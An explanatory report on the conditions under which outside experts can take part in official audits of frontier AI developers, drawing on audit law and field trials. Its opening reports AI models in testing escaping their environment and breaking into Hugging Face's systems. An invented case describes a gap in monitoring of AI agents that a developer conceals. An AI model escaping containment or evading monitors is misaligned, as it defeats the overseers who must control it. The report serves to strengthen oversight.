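# Conditions under which non-state experts can take part in official AI audit bodies

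## What an official AI audit body is and who counts as an outside expert

An official audit body is an organisation that one or more states set up or run to examine whether another organisation meets its duties and to report the result. The best-known kind is the national audit office, which checks how a government uses public money. An official AI audit body would examine frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Because it would examine private businesses rather than the government that created it, it would be closer to a bank supervisor or a nuclear inspectorate than to an audit office. An outside expert is a person or organisation that takes part in such an examination without being a state official or working for the organisation being examined. A university researcher or a non-profit testing group could be an outside expert.

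How such people might take part became a pressing question in autumn 2026. In July, AI models that OpenAI was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recounts that in September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised independent evaluators access close to that of an employee. That month, companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence also pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. In November OpenAI named its first assessors, and researchers complained to NPR, the American public radio network, that the access fell far short of the promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026). California sued OpenAI the same month, according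 to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. By then there seemed to be broad support for letting outsiders evaluate AI companies from within, but the companies still set the terms of access.

### Audit, inspection, evaluation and investigation

Four words for examining a company overlap in ordinary use, and the differences decide what an outsider has a right to look at.

Evaluation is the broadest of these terms. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses it for any activity that measures, characterises or analyses the properties of AI models and systems, or of the organisations that run them. At a developer, evaluators usually test a model, for example by giving it a set of hacking tasks and counting how many it completes. That count does not by itself show whether the developer has met a duty.

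ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international standard for this vocabulary, defines inspection as examining an object and determining whether it conforms to detailed requirements or, using professional judgement, to general ones. Inspection suits a developer's safeguards. For example, if a rule says that AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) must have no route from a test environment to the internet, the inspector can look for one. If the rule requires only "adequate" containment, the finding depends on the inspector's skill.

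An audit also needs requirements that someone has set beforehand. ISO/IEC define an audit as obtaining relevant information about an object and evaluating it objectively to determine how far the object fulfils those requirements. INTOSAI's *Fundamental Principles of Public-Sector Auditing* (2019), the common standard of the world's national audit offices, defines it in much the same way. At a developer, the natural object is company practice, such as who approved a release, whether anyone read the alarms, and whether the firm followed its own published safety policy. Evaluations and inspections can supply part of the evidence. The criteria are the weak spot, because a dangerous practice that no standard mentions could pass an audit. Brundage and colleagues insist that auditing is worth little without meaningful safety standards to audit against.

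An investigation starts from an incident and works backwards. The EU's law on air accidents, as published on EUR-Lex, defines a safety investigation as a process conducted by an investigation authority to prevent accidents and incidents, so the investigator may follow a cause even where nobody broke a rule. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) gives the analysis of AI incidents the same purpose and includes better organisational practice among the means. An investigator's access heavily affects what they can conclude. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) describes an imagined incident that supports different conclusions for three investigators with different levels of access. The company that made the model has "white-box" access, so it can see the model's inner workings; the firm that deployed it has partial, "grey-box" access; and the regulator or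 outside response team has "black-box" access, the least of the three, and must work from the system's outward behaviour.

### Four roles that people confuse

To decide whether an examiner counts as an outside expert, it is more useful to ask whose mandate they work under and who can end the work than to use the standard categories of first, second and third party, which writers define differently. By the definitions in *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), an evaluator who works for a developer under contract carries out a second-party audit, and only an organisation with no contract is a third party. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls the same evaluator an "external" auditor and uses "third-party" for regulators, journalists and others whom the company did not hire. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) records that some people would call a hired consultant a third party,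 but that the work may still not count as external oversight because of who pays. ISO/IEC classify an outside body's work as first-party, the same category as checking oneself, if the body acts on behalf of the examined organisation and under its control.

A member of a state body holds a seat on it and shares in its decisions. In some countries the national audit office is a court whose judges have authority over state accountants. These judges are members, but they are also officials, so they are not outside experts. A professor who took a part-time seat on an inspection commission while keeping her university post would be both a member and an outside expert.

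A state body can also appoint an expert for one task. INTOSAI allows this when an audit needs techniques that the office lacks. For example, an audit office might engage a computer scientist to test a single system. The expert answers the body's question and has no vote on the report. The EU's scientific panel is a standing version of this role, made up of independent experts whom the European Commission appoints to support enforcement of the AI Act.

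The law can also require a company to hire a private auditor. Under Illinois' SB 315, as Charnock and colleagues describe it, large frontier developers must retain a third party each year to audit their compliance with the act.

An evaluator that a developer hires or lets in does not work under such a statute. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has access to Anthropic's internal systems because Anthropic decided to give it access, as the company announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

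Strictly speaking, only the member and the appointed expert take part in an official body. They act under its mandate, and their findings go into its report. The Illinois auditor does work that the state wants done but is outside government, and METR's work at Anthropic is further removed from government. The same organisation can change roles from one job to the next. METR would be an appointed expert if a government institute commissioned it to test a model, but not if the institute only read its published report.

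The two outer roles still matter because much of the present scrutiny comes from them. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) makes this point most strongly, stating that safety claims about AI systems rest entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by vendors they select. "Entirely" is an overstatement, since official institutes in the United Kingdom and the United States have tested models before release, and Brundage and colleagues credit them with finding problems that developers then fixed.

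### Why states admit outsiders, and why they hesitate

The most obvious reason to involve outside experts is that governments lack specialist staff. Frontier AI changes fast and needs deep specialisation, and Brundage and colleagues argue that most governments struggle to build and keep that expertise at scale. For example, the Associated Press reports in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* that the American institute that tests AI models has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and no permanent director.

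Credibility is another reason to include outside experts. Developers choose between safety and speed while competing with one another, and cohesive teams talk themselves out of doubts. Outsiders with no stake in the launch date are easier to believe, and they sometimes notice problems that insiders miss. Charnock and colleagues report that when METR tested part of Anthropic's internal monitoring in March 2026, it found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. A state body that includes such people gains some of their credibility with the public.

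The third reason to include outside experts is that an official body can also give way to political pressure. The Associated Press reports that the American institute has stopped publishing its research, and that its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this arrangement could lead to altered or muted findings, while others expect it to bring prominence and perhaps money. Aviation keeps airlines, regulators and accident investigators in separate institutions, and *Beyond Training* (2026) contends that without this separation, operators tend to suppress incident reports or regulators tend to politicise them. An outside expert with a right to speak would provide a little of that separation inside a single body. This may be the best of the three reasons, but it is also the one a government has least incentive to act on.

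The need for secrecy weighs against including outside experts. Anthropic withholds some safety information because it could help malicious actors, and some because it is commercially sensitive. People who work on site are likely to see more of this material, some of it by accident. A state body that brings in outsiders risks a leak by someone it does not employ.

Developers fear being sued over improprieties that outsiders uncover, while outsiders have reason to fear that developers will sue them. Brundage and colleagues propose legal safe harbours for auditors who act in good faith and follow best practice, but caution that this protection must not leave a gap in liability.

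The objection most deeply rooted in public audit is that outside experts divide authority. INTOSAI holds that an audit office has sole responsibility for its opinion, and that using other people's work does not reduce it. *Regulation (EU) No 996/2010* (2010), the air accident law, likewise places investigations under the control of an independent authority to prevent conflicts of interest and external interference. Both rules are sensible, but they give the body a reason to keep final decisions for itself, so an expert may supply the crucial evidence and have no say in how the body describes it.

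Some would avoid the difficulty by leaving most of the work outside the state. Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors under public oversight, partly because this spreads power over AI among several institutions. They also acknowledge that private audit firms that earned most of their revenue from a few large clients missed the frauds at Enron and Wirecard. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (Center for Democracy and Technology, 2026) similarly warns that a badly built system of outside assessment could do more to protect AI companies than people. Moving experts out of the state therefore changes who might put pressure on them but does not remove the pressure.

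### Five conditions and an invented case

Whether an outside expert can find anything out, and say so, depends on five conditions.

- Legal standing: the expert takes part on a recognised legal basis that the examined organisation cannot withdraw at will. (Lawyers also use "standing" for the right to sue, which is a different thing.)
- Procedures: rules settle who chooses, pays, instructs and removes the expert, who sets the scope, and how the parties resolve disputes.
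- Continuous presence: the expert is on site, or connected to the same systems as the staff, with no fixed end date.
- Information rights: the expert can enforce a claim to see documents, systems and data and to question staff.
- Dissenting reports: an expert who disagrees with the official finding, or with what the body left out of it, can publish that disagreement.

Suppose a state audit body is examining a developer and has appointed an outside expert on monitoring. The developer uses AI agents in its own research, and a second system monitors them and raises an alarm when one does something forbidden. For five weeks, the monitoring system has not monitored any actions on one cluster of computers. Two engineers know about this, but the developer still states in its public safety report that monitoring covers all agent activity.

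With all five conditions in place, the expert notices that alarms from one cluster stopped on a certain day. She asks for the raw logs and gets them, and an engineer explains what happened. The developer disputes how much the gap matters, and the audit body cuts the finding to a vague half-sentence. She publishes a two-page dissent that describes the failure but omits details an attacker could use.

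If an outside expert has no legal standing, the developer can cancel her pass on the day she asks for the logs and mention a security review. The developer has broken no rule, and she has only a suspicion.

If an outside expert has standing but nobody has settled the procedures, the developer could limit what she examines without removing her. It might propose that the examination cover only the tests it ran on the model before release. An audit body that is short of staff and glad of the cooperation might agree, which would exclude the monitoring system. An official who finds the expert tiresome could also replace her. Similar narrowing by developers is already normal in private assessments, where they can substantially influence timing, scope and publication, according to Brundage and colleagues.

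An outside expert without a continuous presence at the developer might visit for a week in March and a week in October. If a gap opens in April and the engineers close it in May, both her reports could be accurate and neither would mention it. Charnock and colleagues would accept periodic reviews, with a return visit after any serious incident, only as an interim measure where continuous assessment is not yet feasible. A return visit would not help in this case if the developer told nobody about the incident.

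An expert without information rights can sit in the office every day and see only the dashboard. If she asks for the logs, the developer may give her a summary compiled from the same faulty system. If she asks to speak to the engineer, a manager may tell her that he is not on the approved list. Outsiders often learn where to look by talking to employees, who "help you find your blind spots," Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR in a story that Boise State Public Radio carried.

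In the last case, the expert has everything except the right to dissent. She has seen the logs and heard the engineer's account, but the body leaves the failure out of its report. Her confidentiality agreement covers everything she saw, so she cannot disclose it herself. *Question mark over AI giants' audits*, an opinion piece in the Financial Express, proposes that the record of a private evaluation should at least give the reasons for any redaction and say whether there was a material disagreement, even when technical details must stay secret. The same rule would help here, because without it a reader cannot tell whether the audit found no failure or the body left one out.

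Some of these failures are harder to spot than others. If a developer expels an expert, people may hear of it, but a narrow scope, a badly timed visit or a doctored summary produces a reassuring report that nobody has reason to question, which is arguably worse than having no report.

Even when all five conditions are met, the expert cannot make the developer repair its monitoring. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) quotes Bogen, of the Center for Democracy and Technology, as saying in September that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools." Apollo Research, one of the groups now assessing OpenAI, raises the same concern in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) about findings that carry little weight in a developer's decisions. The state has the power to issue orders,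 impose fines and stop a release, and an official body can connect an expert's finding to those powers in a way that a private contract cannot.

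## What gives an outsider legal standing

An outside expert needs a legal basis for taking part in an official audit body, and the strength of that basis depends mainly on who can revoke it. The five common bases are listed here from weakest to strongest.

| Basis | Who can end it | What powers come with it | Protection from lawsuits and retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invitation | The examined organisation, at any time | Whatever the host allows | Only what the general law gives everyone |
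| Contract with the examined organisation | Either side, on the terms they agreed | Those the contract lists | Whatever the outsider managed to negotiate |
| Memorandum with a state body | The state body | A share in the body's own powers, under its direction | Varies, and the body may ask the outsider to waive claims |
| Appointment under a statute | The appointing body, within the limits of the statute | Those the statute gives or lets the body delegate | Sometimes the same immunity that officials have |
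| Right under a statute or treaty | The legislature or, for a treaty, the state that joined it | Those the law lists | Often part of the same law |

An invitation gives no legal standing in the sense used here, because the examined organisation can withdraw it at any time. A contract is somewhat better, because the evaluator may be able to sue if the developer ends it early, although a court would be more likely to award money than to order the developer to let the evaluator back in. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) adds that a contract is weakest when the stakes are highest, because a company that stands to lose years of work can pull out, restructure or move the work to a country that the contract does not reach.

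Under a memorandum, the state body can remove the outsider, but the examined organisation no longer can. The state body usually has less reason to do so. An appointment under a statute is similar, but the law fixes more of the terms. For example, the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate general-purpose AI models on its behalf. Outsiders are protected from removal by both the examined organisation and the state body only if their right to take part comes directly from a statute or treaty.

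The order is not strict. A five-year contract with a heavy penalty for early termination could protect an evaluator better than a memorandum with an audit office whose new chair dislikes outsiders. Laws also tend to give rights to a class, such as employees or non-governmental organisations, and let an official decide which member takes part.

### Citizens on Philippine audit teams

The Commission on Audit, the national audit office of the Philippines, has let private citizens join some of its audit teams since 2012, partly because of a shortage of auditors. It has about 7,000 for 61,000 government agencies, according to *Citizen Participatory Audit (PH0046)*, a review by the Open Government Partnership, an international initiative that the Philippines helped to found. Maria Gracia Pulido Tan, who started the scheme as the Commission's chair, also argued on principle in the Inquirer's *Citizen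 participatory audit* that government money belongs to the public, who should therefore help to account for it.

The scheme is based on the Philippine constitution, not a statute. The constitution gives the Commission exclusive authority to set the scope of its audits and choose its methods, and the Commission decided that working with citizens was a method. The Global Initiative for Fiscal Transparency's *Citizen Participatory Audit in the Philippines* mentions a second constitutional basis, the right of the people and their organisations to take a reasonable part in public decisions. That provision is helpful, but probably too general for a volunteer to enforce in court.

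In 2018 the Commission made the scheme permanent by resolution. A Senate bill would have put the scheme into law, but the Open Government Partnership's reviewers found that the bill had not passed by the end of the 2017–2019 action plan. The Manila Bulletin's *COA institutionalizing Citizen Participatory Audit* (2023) reports that Commissioner Roland Café Pondoc still traced the scheme to the Commission's constitutional authority over audit methods. A later Commission could presumably end the scheme with another resolution.

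The Commission describes how volunteers join an audit team in an account published in 2022 by INTOSAI WGEA, the environmental working group of the world's national audit offices. The Commission chooses the subject of the audit and looks for civil society organisations that are interested in it, have no conflict of interest and are willing to work unpaid. These organisations nominate members for training, which covers how the audit will run and may include a rehearsal. Each organisation then signs a memorandum of agreement with the Commission and nominates its trained members for the audit itself. The chair, or an official acting for the chair, signs a letter authorising each volunteer, who becomes a full member of the audit team by countersigning it. People who belong to no organisation can sign a memorandum of their own.

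The Commission first used this procedure for a flood-control project in Metro Manila, where the volunteers included an engineer, an accountant and a social worker. Volunteers see the same documents as the state auditors and can take part in any stage, from planning to checking whether an agency has acted on the recommendations. The audited agency cannot formally veto them, because they take part under the Commission's mandate. But for the flood-control audit, the head of the audited department also signed the memorandum, because the Commission thought a trial run would need his support.

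Volunteers promise in a notarised statement not to share confidential information about the audit outside the team and the Commission without the Commission's written permission or a court order. A breach can lead to criminal or civil liability, and the Commission reserves the right to claim damages. Volunteers also sign a waiver releasing the Commission from claims over accidental injury, and under the memorandum they are not its employees. These documents therefore mostly protect the Commission, and none of the clauses that INTOSAI WGEA lists provides for defending a volunteer whom an official sues over a finding.

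Some of the organisations found the confidentiality rule hard to accept. They were used to telling the press about a suspicious transaction as soon as they found one, but Philippine law forbids the Commission to disclose anything about an audit while it is under way.

Volunteers have strong standing against the agency they audit but weak standing against the Commission, which also keeps control of the work. Tan made it a condition from the start that citizens would work under the Commission's direct supervision and that partner organisations would not run parallel audits. According to the Global Initiative for Fiscal Transparency, a volunteer's views on method carry as much weight as those of anyone else on the team, but only while the team agrees. A dispute goes first to the team's supervisor and director and, in extreme cases, to the chair and two commissioners who head the Commission,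 whose decision is final. Volunteers may choose to co-sign the working papers and the report, so one who disagrees can decline to sign.

### What the citizen audits achieved

The audits have covered flood defences, rubbish collection, rural roads and school toilets, among other things. Volunteers have mostly carried out surveys, interviews and physical inspections, and have made possible some audits that the Commission could not have staffed alone. In one case, 44 citizens and 23 state auditors audited a sample of 158 school buildings in Metro Manila.

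The most serious result came from an audit of the Department of Education's building programme. According to the Open Government Partnership's *Featured Commitment*, the findings were so sensitive that the Commission upgraded the audit to a fraud report. In the flood-control audit, the audited department began to carry out the recommendations before the report came out. The Commission credits this to having citizens on the team, which is plausible, but there was no similar audit without citizens for comparison.

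Independent evidence is thinner. In *Engage Civil Society in Public Audit (PH0022)*, which covers the action plan that began in 2013, reviewers for the Open Government Partnership rated the scheme's early results as "major". For 2017–2019 they rated the results as only "marginal". Part of this drop may be because the rating measures change, and the scheme was already running by 2017. But the reviewers also looked for signs that the later audits had made the government more accountable, such as investigations into misused funds, and found none. The government said citizens had helped to check whether agencies acted on recommendations, but offered no evidence of what the citizens did.

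Joy Aceron of the monitoring group Government Watch, who had earlier reviewed the scheme for the Open Government Partnership, is more critical. Aceron (2025), in *Keys to effective participatory audit and comments on the related proposed legislation*, complains that the Commission draws citizens into its usual way of auditing until they become "warm bodies or assistants." She would let them help design the method and choose the subjects. She was commenting on Pasig City's plan for its own participatory audit, and she warned that accreditation "in the hands of a wrong government" could compromise the groups that take part. She proposed that the city also support organisations that monitor projects independently and write their own reports. The Commission's ban on parallel audits rules out such an arrangement within its own scheme.

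The Commission can reasonably defend its control over the work, because its findings can end up in court and so have to meet standards of evidence that a campaigning group may not apply. Yet this control makes it hard to tell whether the citizens are checking the auditors or merely helping them. The Commission is proud of Anthony Septimo, a former critic who became one of its champions after joining the flood-control audit. He may have changed his mind because he saw honest work up close, or because people tend to go easier on an institution once they belong to it. Either way, his case is a reason to want some experts who can take part without depending on the body's goodwill.

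### The right to accompany a workplace inspector

American workplace law lets outsiders join some government inspections. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 gives employees the right to have a representative accompany a federal inspector around their workplace. The regulations used to say that this representative should be an employee, with an exception for outsiders such as safety engineers if the inspector saw a need for them. In April 2024 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which carries out the inspections, issued a rule clarifying that employees may choose any kind of outsider, including someone from a union or a community group. The inspector must still find good cause to think the outsider "reasonably necessary" to an effective and thorough inspection. An outsider can meet this test by knowing the hazards or speaking the workers' language.

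The right in the Act belongs to the employees, so an outsider can take part only if they choose her and the inspector agrees that she is needed. She can walk round with the inspector and point things out, but she cannot issue a citation or order the employer to fix anything, and the inspector can send her away if she disrupts the visit. The Act's ban on retaliation protects employees, so it does little for an outsider.

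There is also an exception for areas that contain trade secrets, where the employer can insist that the employees' representative be one of its own staff. This does limited harm in a warehouse, but at a frontier AI developer, where the code, training methods and models may all be trade secrets, a similar exception could keep an outside expert out of nearly every area relevant to an audit.

Employers have resisted this kind of access for years. In 2013 OSHA said in a letter that workers without a union could choose a union representative to accompany an inspector. A business group sued, and in 2017 a federal judge in Texas let the case proceed because the letter appeared to contradict the regulation then in force. OSHA, by then under a new administration, withdrew the letter a few months later. In May 2024, shortly before the 2024 rule took effect, the US Chamber of Commerce and other business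 groups sued in Texas to challenge it, arguing among other things that it went beyond what the Act allows.

A formal rule is harder to undo than a letter, but a court can strike down the rule and a later administration can repeal it. Only Congress can take away the right in the Act itself. This is an argument for stating the outsider's role explicitly in an AI audit law, rather than leaving an agency to infer it later.

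### Civil society groups in prison inspection

Few other outsiders have as much legal protection as prison inspectors do under international law. The 2002 Optional Protocol to the UN Convention against Torture requires every country that joins it to have a national body that visits prisons, police cells and other places where the state holds people. The body chooses where to go and whom to interview, and can speak to detainees in private. The protocol forbids punishing a person or organisation for giving the body information, even if the information is false. Countries must also give the body's members the privileges and immunities they need to work independently.

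Slovenia gave the task to its human rights ombudsman, a state official. But under the 2006 law ratifying the protocol, the ombudsman carries out the work together with non-governmental and humanitarian organisations selected through a public call. People from these organisations join the ombudsman's staff on visits. They must first promise in writing to follow the ombudsman's instructions and the same confidentiality rules as the staff.

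This is close to the Philippine arrangement, except that the Philippine Commission invented its scheme and could drop it. Slovenian law names such organisations as partners, so an ombudsman who found one tiresome could choose another at the next call but could not lawfully do without them altogether.

The inspectors can make recommendations, but they cannot free a prisoner, close a cell block or discipline a guard. The protocol obliges the authorities to examine the recommendations and discuss with the inspectors how to carry them out. The state must also publish the body's annual report. The inspectors therefore have a right to an answer, which is more than a right to be present but less than a power to act. Such a right would help the expert in the invented case a lot, because the developer would have to respond in substance to her point about the gap in its monitoring.

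### Whether an evaluator needs the power to stop things

Rosenbacke and colleagues think a right to an answer is not enough. In their view, people control a system only if they can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision behind it and stop the system in time to change the outcome. They must also be held accountable if they fail to act. A frontier developer builds its system and decides what to do with it, while outside evaluators can examine it and give warnings. As far as Rosenbacke and colleagues can see, nobody outside the company can stop the system.

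Their main comparison is with bank supervision, which Anthropic gave as a model for its plan to let evaluators work inside the company. They argue that a bank supervisor has three things the evaluators would lack. The bank cannot stop paying the supervisor out of annoyance. The supervisor can go from a question to a warning and then to an order, and both sides know this in advance. And the supervisor can act, for example by blocking a dividend or requiring the bank to raise more capital. This power to act gives force to the other two, since a company can safely ignore a warning if it knows that no order will follow. They conclude that an evaluator who has only a desk in the building is an auditor, and that an audit comes after the training run has finished.

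They propose a team inside each developer that could halt a short, published list of actions:

- starting a training run above a set amount of computing power
- releasing a model above a set level of capability
- letting AI agents operate outside a closed test environment.

Under one proposal, a concern would go to a named senior person at the company, then to the board and then to an independent body, with a time limit at each step. The person with the power to halt would not report to the chief executive. The proposal suggests that a contract could create these arrangements at first, but a law would be needed to make them last.

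The paper's own examples show that having a power does not guarantee its use. The Swiss financial regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years and had used many of its powers, but never the strongest, before the bank collapsed in 2023. The paper's Swedish example suggests that a body can have influence without a veto. Senior judges in Sweden publish an opinion on whether a proposed law is legally sound before parliament votes on it. They cannot block the law, but a government that ignores them has to do so in public. Three of the paper's four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind, and the paper offers its historical examples as illustrations rather than proof.

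Liability is a serious difficulty with giving outsiders this power. If an evaluator halts a training run by mistake, the developer loses time and money and may fall behind a competitor. If the evaluator lets a run go ahead and it causes harm, the victims may seek damages. A small non-profit could not pay in either case. States often protect their own supervisors from this liability. In Britain, the financial regulators are largely exempt from damages unless they act in bad faith. A contract could stop the developer from suing the evaluator, but it could not bind injured people who never signed it. Without legal protection, a sensible evaluator might use the power too rarely, or use it whenever there was any doubt, depending on which kind of lawsuit seemed more likely. Rosenbacke and colleagues similarly warn that people with too much personal exposure choose whichever decision is easiest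 to defend.

Whoever holds this power would also need to be accountable to the public. Halting a major model affects its users, the company's investors and perhaps a government that relies on it. It is not obvious why a private group that AI companies agreed to let in should make that decision for everyone else. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept much of this. They would set rules on what evidence a halt requires and how long it can last, allow a quick appeal, and publish every override of the supervisor with the name and reasons of the person responsible. They would also review the supervisor's decisions not to act, which is a good response to the Credit Suisse problem. But a body with all these features and a statutory basis is more or less a public regulator.

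In an official AI audit body, officials should probably hold the power to halt, since they can answer for it to courts and a legislature. The outside expert should have a legal right to ask them to use that power and to get a written answer within days.

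## Procedures for choosing, paying, instructing and removing outside experts

A law can give outside experts a right to take part and still leave the important decisions to others, who choose the experts, pay them, tell them what to examine and decide whether they stay. Economists have tested some of these arrangements in randomised trials in India and Indonesia, and American accident investigators have detailed rules for most of them.

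### Nomination, selection and conflicts of interest

Whoever nominates the candidates can often leave the final selection to others and still largely determine who gets the job. If a developer nominates three evaluators, all of which depend on it for contracts, it has already made most of the choice, even though the audit body formally picks one. A veto has much the same effect, because a developer that can reject candidates without giving reasons can keep rejecting them until it gets one it likes. In private evaluations, developers usually choose the evaluator outright.

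The Philippine Commission on Audit keeps the audited agency out of both steps, but it decides which organisations to approach, so it may leave out groups it does not know or does not like. Slovenia's public call is better in this respect because organisations can put themselves forward.

An AI audit body could take applications from anyone, invite universities and professional societies to nominate people, and choose among them by published criteria. The developer being audited would probably need some right to object, since it may know that a candidate is suing it or once leaked its code. It should have to give its reasons in writing, and someone else should decide whether they are good enough.

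The best ground for objecting to an expert is a conflict of interest, meaning a reason to prefer one finding whatever the evidence shows. Clear cases include shares in the developer, a job offer from it, or a consulting contract with it that is due for renewal. An expert who helped build the monitoring system she is examining has a conflict even if she no longer has money at stake, because a bad finding would reflect on her work. An expert who works for a rival developer has the opposite problem, since her employer could gain from a harsh report and from any secrets she learned while writing it.

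Opinions are harder to classify as conflicts of interest. A developer might object to a researcher who has publicly called for a pause in AI training, and a campaign group might object to one who has called the risks of AI overblown. If the audit body treated published opinions as conflicts, it would exclude many of the people who have thought hardest about the subject. It would do better to limit its conflict-of-interest rule to money, employment, litigation and a person's own past work, and to choose a team whose members hold different opinions.

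### Who pays: environmental auditors in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat requires certain polluting factories to hire private auditors, who measure emissions and report to the state's pollution regulator. Traditionally the factory chose and paid the auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing a client. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year field experiment, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), to test whether different incentives would make the reports more honest.

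The experiment covered 473 industrial plants. About half of them carried on under the old system. For the rest, the researchers changed several things together:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could no longer choose a lenient one.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool, so the money no longer came from the plant.
- They sent independent technical staff back to some of the plants to measure the same pollutants again.
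- In the second year, they linked auditors' pay to how closely the original readings matched these re-checks.

The old system was largely corrupt. Auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was usually higher. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (fine dust and soot), when 59% did. Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant was within the limit. The plants they audited then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, about a fifth of the typical spread in readings.

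Because plants were chosen at random for the new rules, the package as a whole very likely caused these changes. The trial cannot show how much each part contributed, since the treated plants got randomly assigned auditors, central payment and re-checks together. The parts may also depend on one another. An auditor who gets the same fee whatever he writes has no reason to report favorably on the plant, but without re-checks he also has little reason to visit it. The accuracy bonus started later, but comparing the first and second years gives weaker evidence of its effect, because other things may have changed in between.

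The fall in pollution also depended on the regulator. An honest report gives a plant a reason to clean up if the authority that receives it can punish the plant. If the honest reports in the study by Duflo and colleagues had gone to an office with no powers, the plants might have done nothing.

The regulator rewrote its audit guidelines in 2015 and now requires random assignment, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network to which the four economists belong. Random assignment may be the hardest part of the reform to copy for frontier AI, because an expert on model theft may know little about biological weapons, while an auditor who can measure smoke at one factory can usually measure it at another. An AI audit body could still draw names at random within each speciality, or choose the main expert for her skill and randomly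 select the person who re-checks her work.

Re-checks would work well for tests of a model. A second team could run the same hacking tasks on the same version and compare the results, as long as the developer had kept that version. An expert's judgement that managers at the company take alarms seriously would be much harder to re-check. Brundage and colleagues propose a looser kind of check, in which AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers pay for independent analysis of how good the audits and auditors are, and the public can read the findings.

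Central payment would be simpler to arrange. The audit body could charge each large developer a levy set by a formula and pay the experts itself. A developer would owe the same amount whether the report was harsh or favorable. Experts would no longer depend on the developer, but those who hoped for another appointment would have a reason to please the audit body. The body could reduce this pressure by fixing each expert's fee and term in advance. Using volunteers, as the Philippine Commission does, avoids fees, but it limits the work to people with another income, which in frontier AI may well come from a developer.

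### State auditors and citizens on Indonesian village roads

The auditors in the Gujarat trial already had an official task, so the trial does not show whether it helps to add outsiders who can only watch and comment. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, tested something closer to this in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money. A typical village received about $8,800, more than its government's usual annual budget. The villagers who ran the project could steal from it by exaggerating how much rock and gravel they had bought, or by charging for labour their neighbours had donated.

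Before construction began, a randomly chosen group of villages learned that the central government's audit agency would definitely audit their project. The other villages had about a 4% chance of an audit. The auditors would inspect the road and the accounts, then present their findings at an open village meeting.

Olken also tried to get more villagers involved in the meetings where the project team had to account for its spending. Anyone could attend in theory, but Javanese villagers consider it rude to turn up without an invitation, and the village head normally decides who gets one. In about a third of the villages, Olken had 300 or 500 invitations handed out before each meeting. In another third, each invitation came with an anonymous comment form, and a member of the research team read out a summary of the replies. Olken assigned these measures to villages at random, independently of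 the audits.

To measure theft, engineers dug holes in the finished roads and worked out how much sand, rock and gravel they contained. The researchers asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages, and Olken compared the estimated cost with what each village claimed to have spent. He also built four short test roads to see how much material is lost during honest construction. On average, about 24% of the reported spending was missing.

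Making an audit certain cut missing spending from 27.7% to 19.2%. For the road alone, this result was borderline statistically significant. When Olken included culverts, retaining walls and similar works, the reduction was about nine percentage points and the evidence was stronger. Each audit cost about $335, and he estimated a net benefit to society of about $250 per village, although the estimate depends on assumptions about how long the roads would last.

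The invitations raised attendance by about 40% and made villagers more likely to discuss possible corruption. But neither the invitations nor the comment forms clearly reduced total missing spending. The estimated reductions of 1.5 to 3 percentage points were too small to distinguish from no effect in a trial of this size.

Participation did sometimes help. Invitations reduced missing wages by 14 to 22 percentage points, probably because workers came to the meetings to defend their own pay. They made no difference to missing materials, which nobody had the same personal reason to check. The comment forms reduced missing spending by roughly five to nine percentage points when schools distributed them, though not all of these estimates were statistically significant, and had no effect when neighbourhood heads did. The heads seem to have favoured people who liked the project, since the forms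 returned through them were more positive even though more money was missing in those villages. The trial's most useful finding about nomination is that the result depended on who chose the respondents, since the form, the question and the promise of anonymity were the same.

The trial does not quite show that outsiders achieve nothing without powers. The villagers did have one power as a group, because their meeting had to approve the accounts before the project team could receive its next instalment. They took a serious step, such as demanding money back or asking for an outside audit, at only about 3% of meetings, and the comment forms raised this share by only 1.5 percentage points. They were also ordinary residents with no training in road building. Olken compared a very large increase in auditing with a modest increase in participation, in a programme that already involved villagers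 more than most.

The state auditors were not especially powerful. They reported a problem in 90% of the villages, but it was usually a missing receipt or an irregular tender, and village officials were rarely prosecuted. Olken suggests that presenting the findings publicly accounted for much of the audits' effect, which was largest where the village head faced re-election within two years. Villages that auditors visited during construction did no better than villages they visited only afterwards, so the expectation of an audit seems to have mattered more than anything the auditors corrected on site.

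Olken did not put citizens on the audit teams, so his results provide little direct evidence about the Philippine scheme. They do suggest that an AI audit body should not expect much from outsiders it merely invites to meetings. These outsiders are a poor substitute for an examiner who is certain to come, check the records and report in public. An outside expert is more likely to be useful if she has a definite task within that examination and officials have to act on what she finds.

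### Who sets the scope

The Indonesian auditors checked the accounts and the construction site, but not who got the jobs. In villages that expected an audit, relatives of the project head were 14 percentage points more likely to have paid work on the road than in other villages, a large increase given that about 30% of all households had such work. Olken thinks that officials may have replaced one kind of corruption with another that the auditors were not looking for. The evidence is only suggestive, he adds, because an official nervous about the audit might have hired relatives because he trusted them to do good work.

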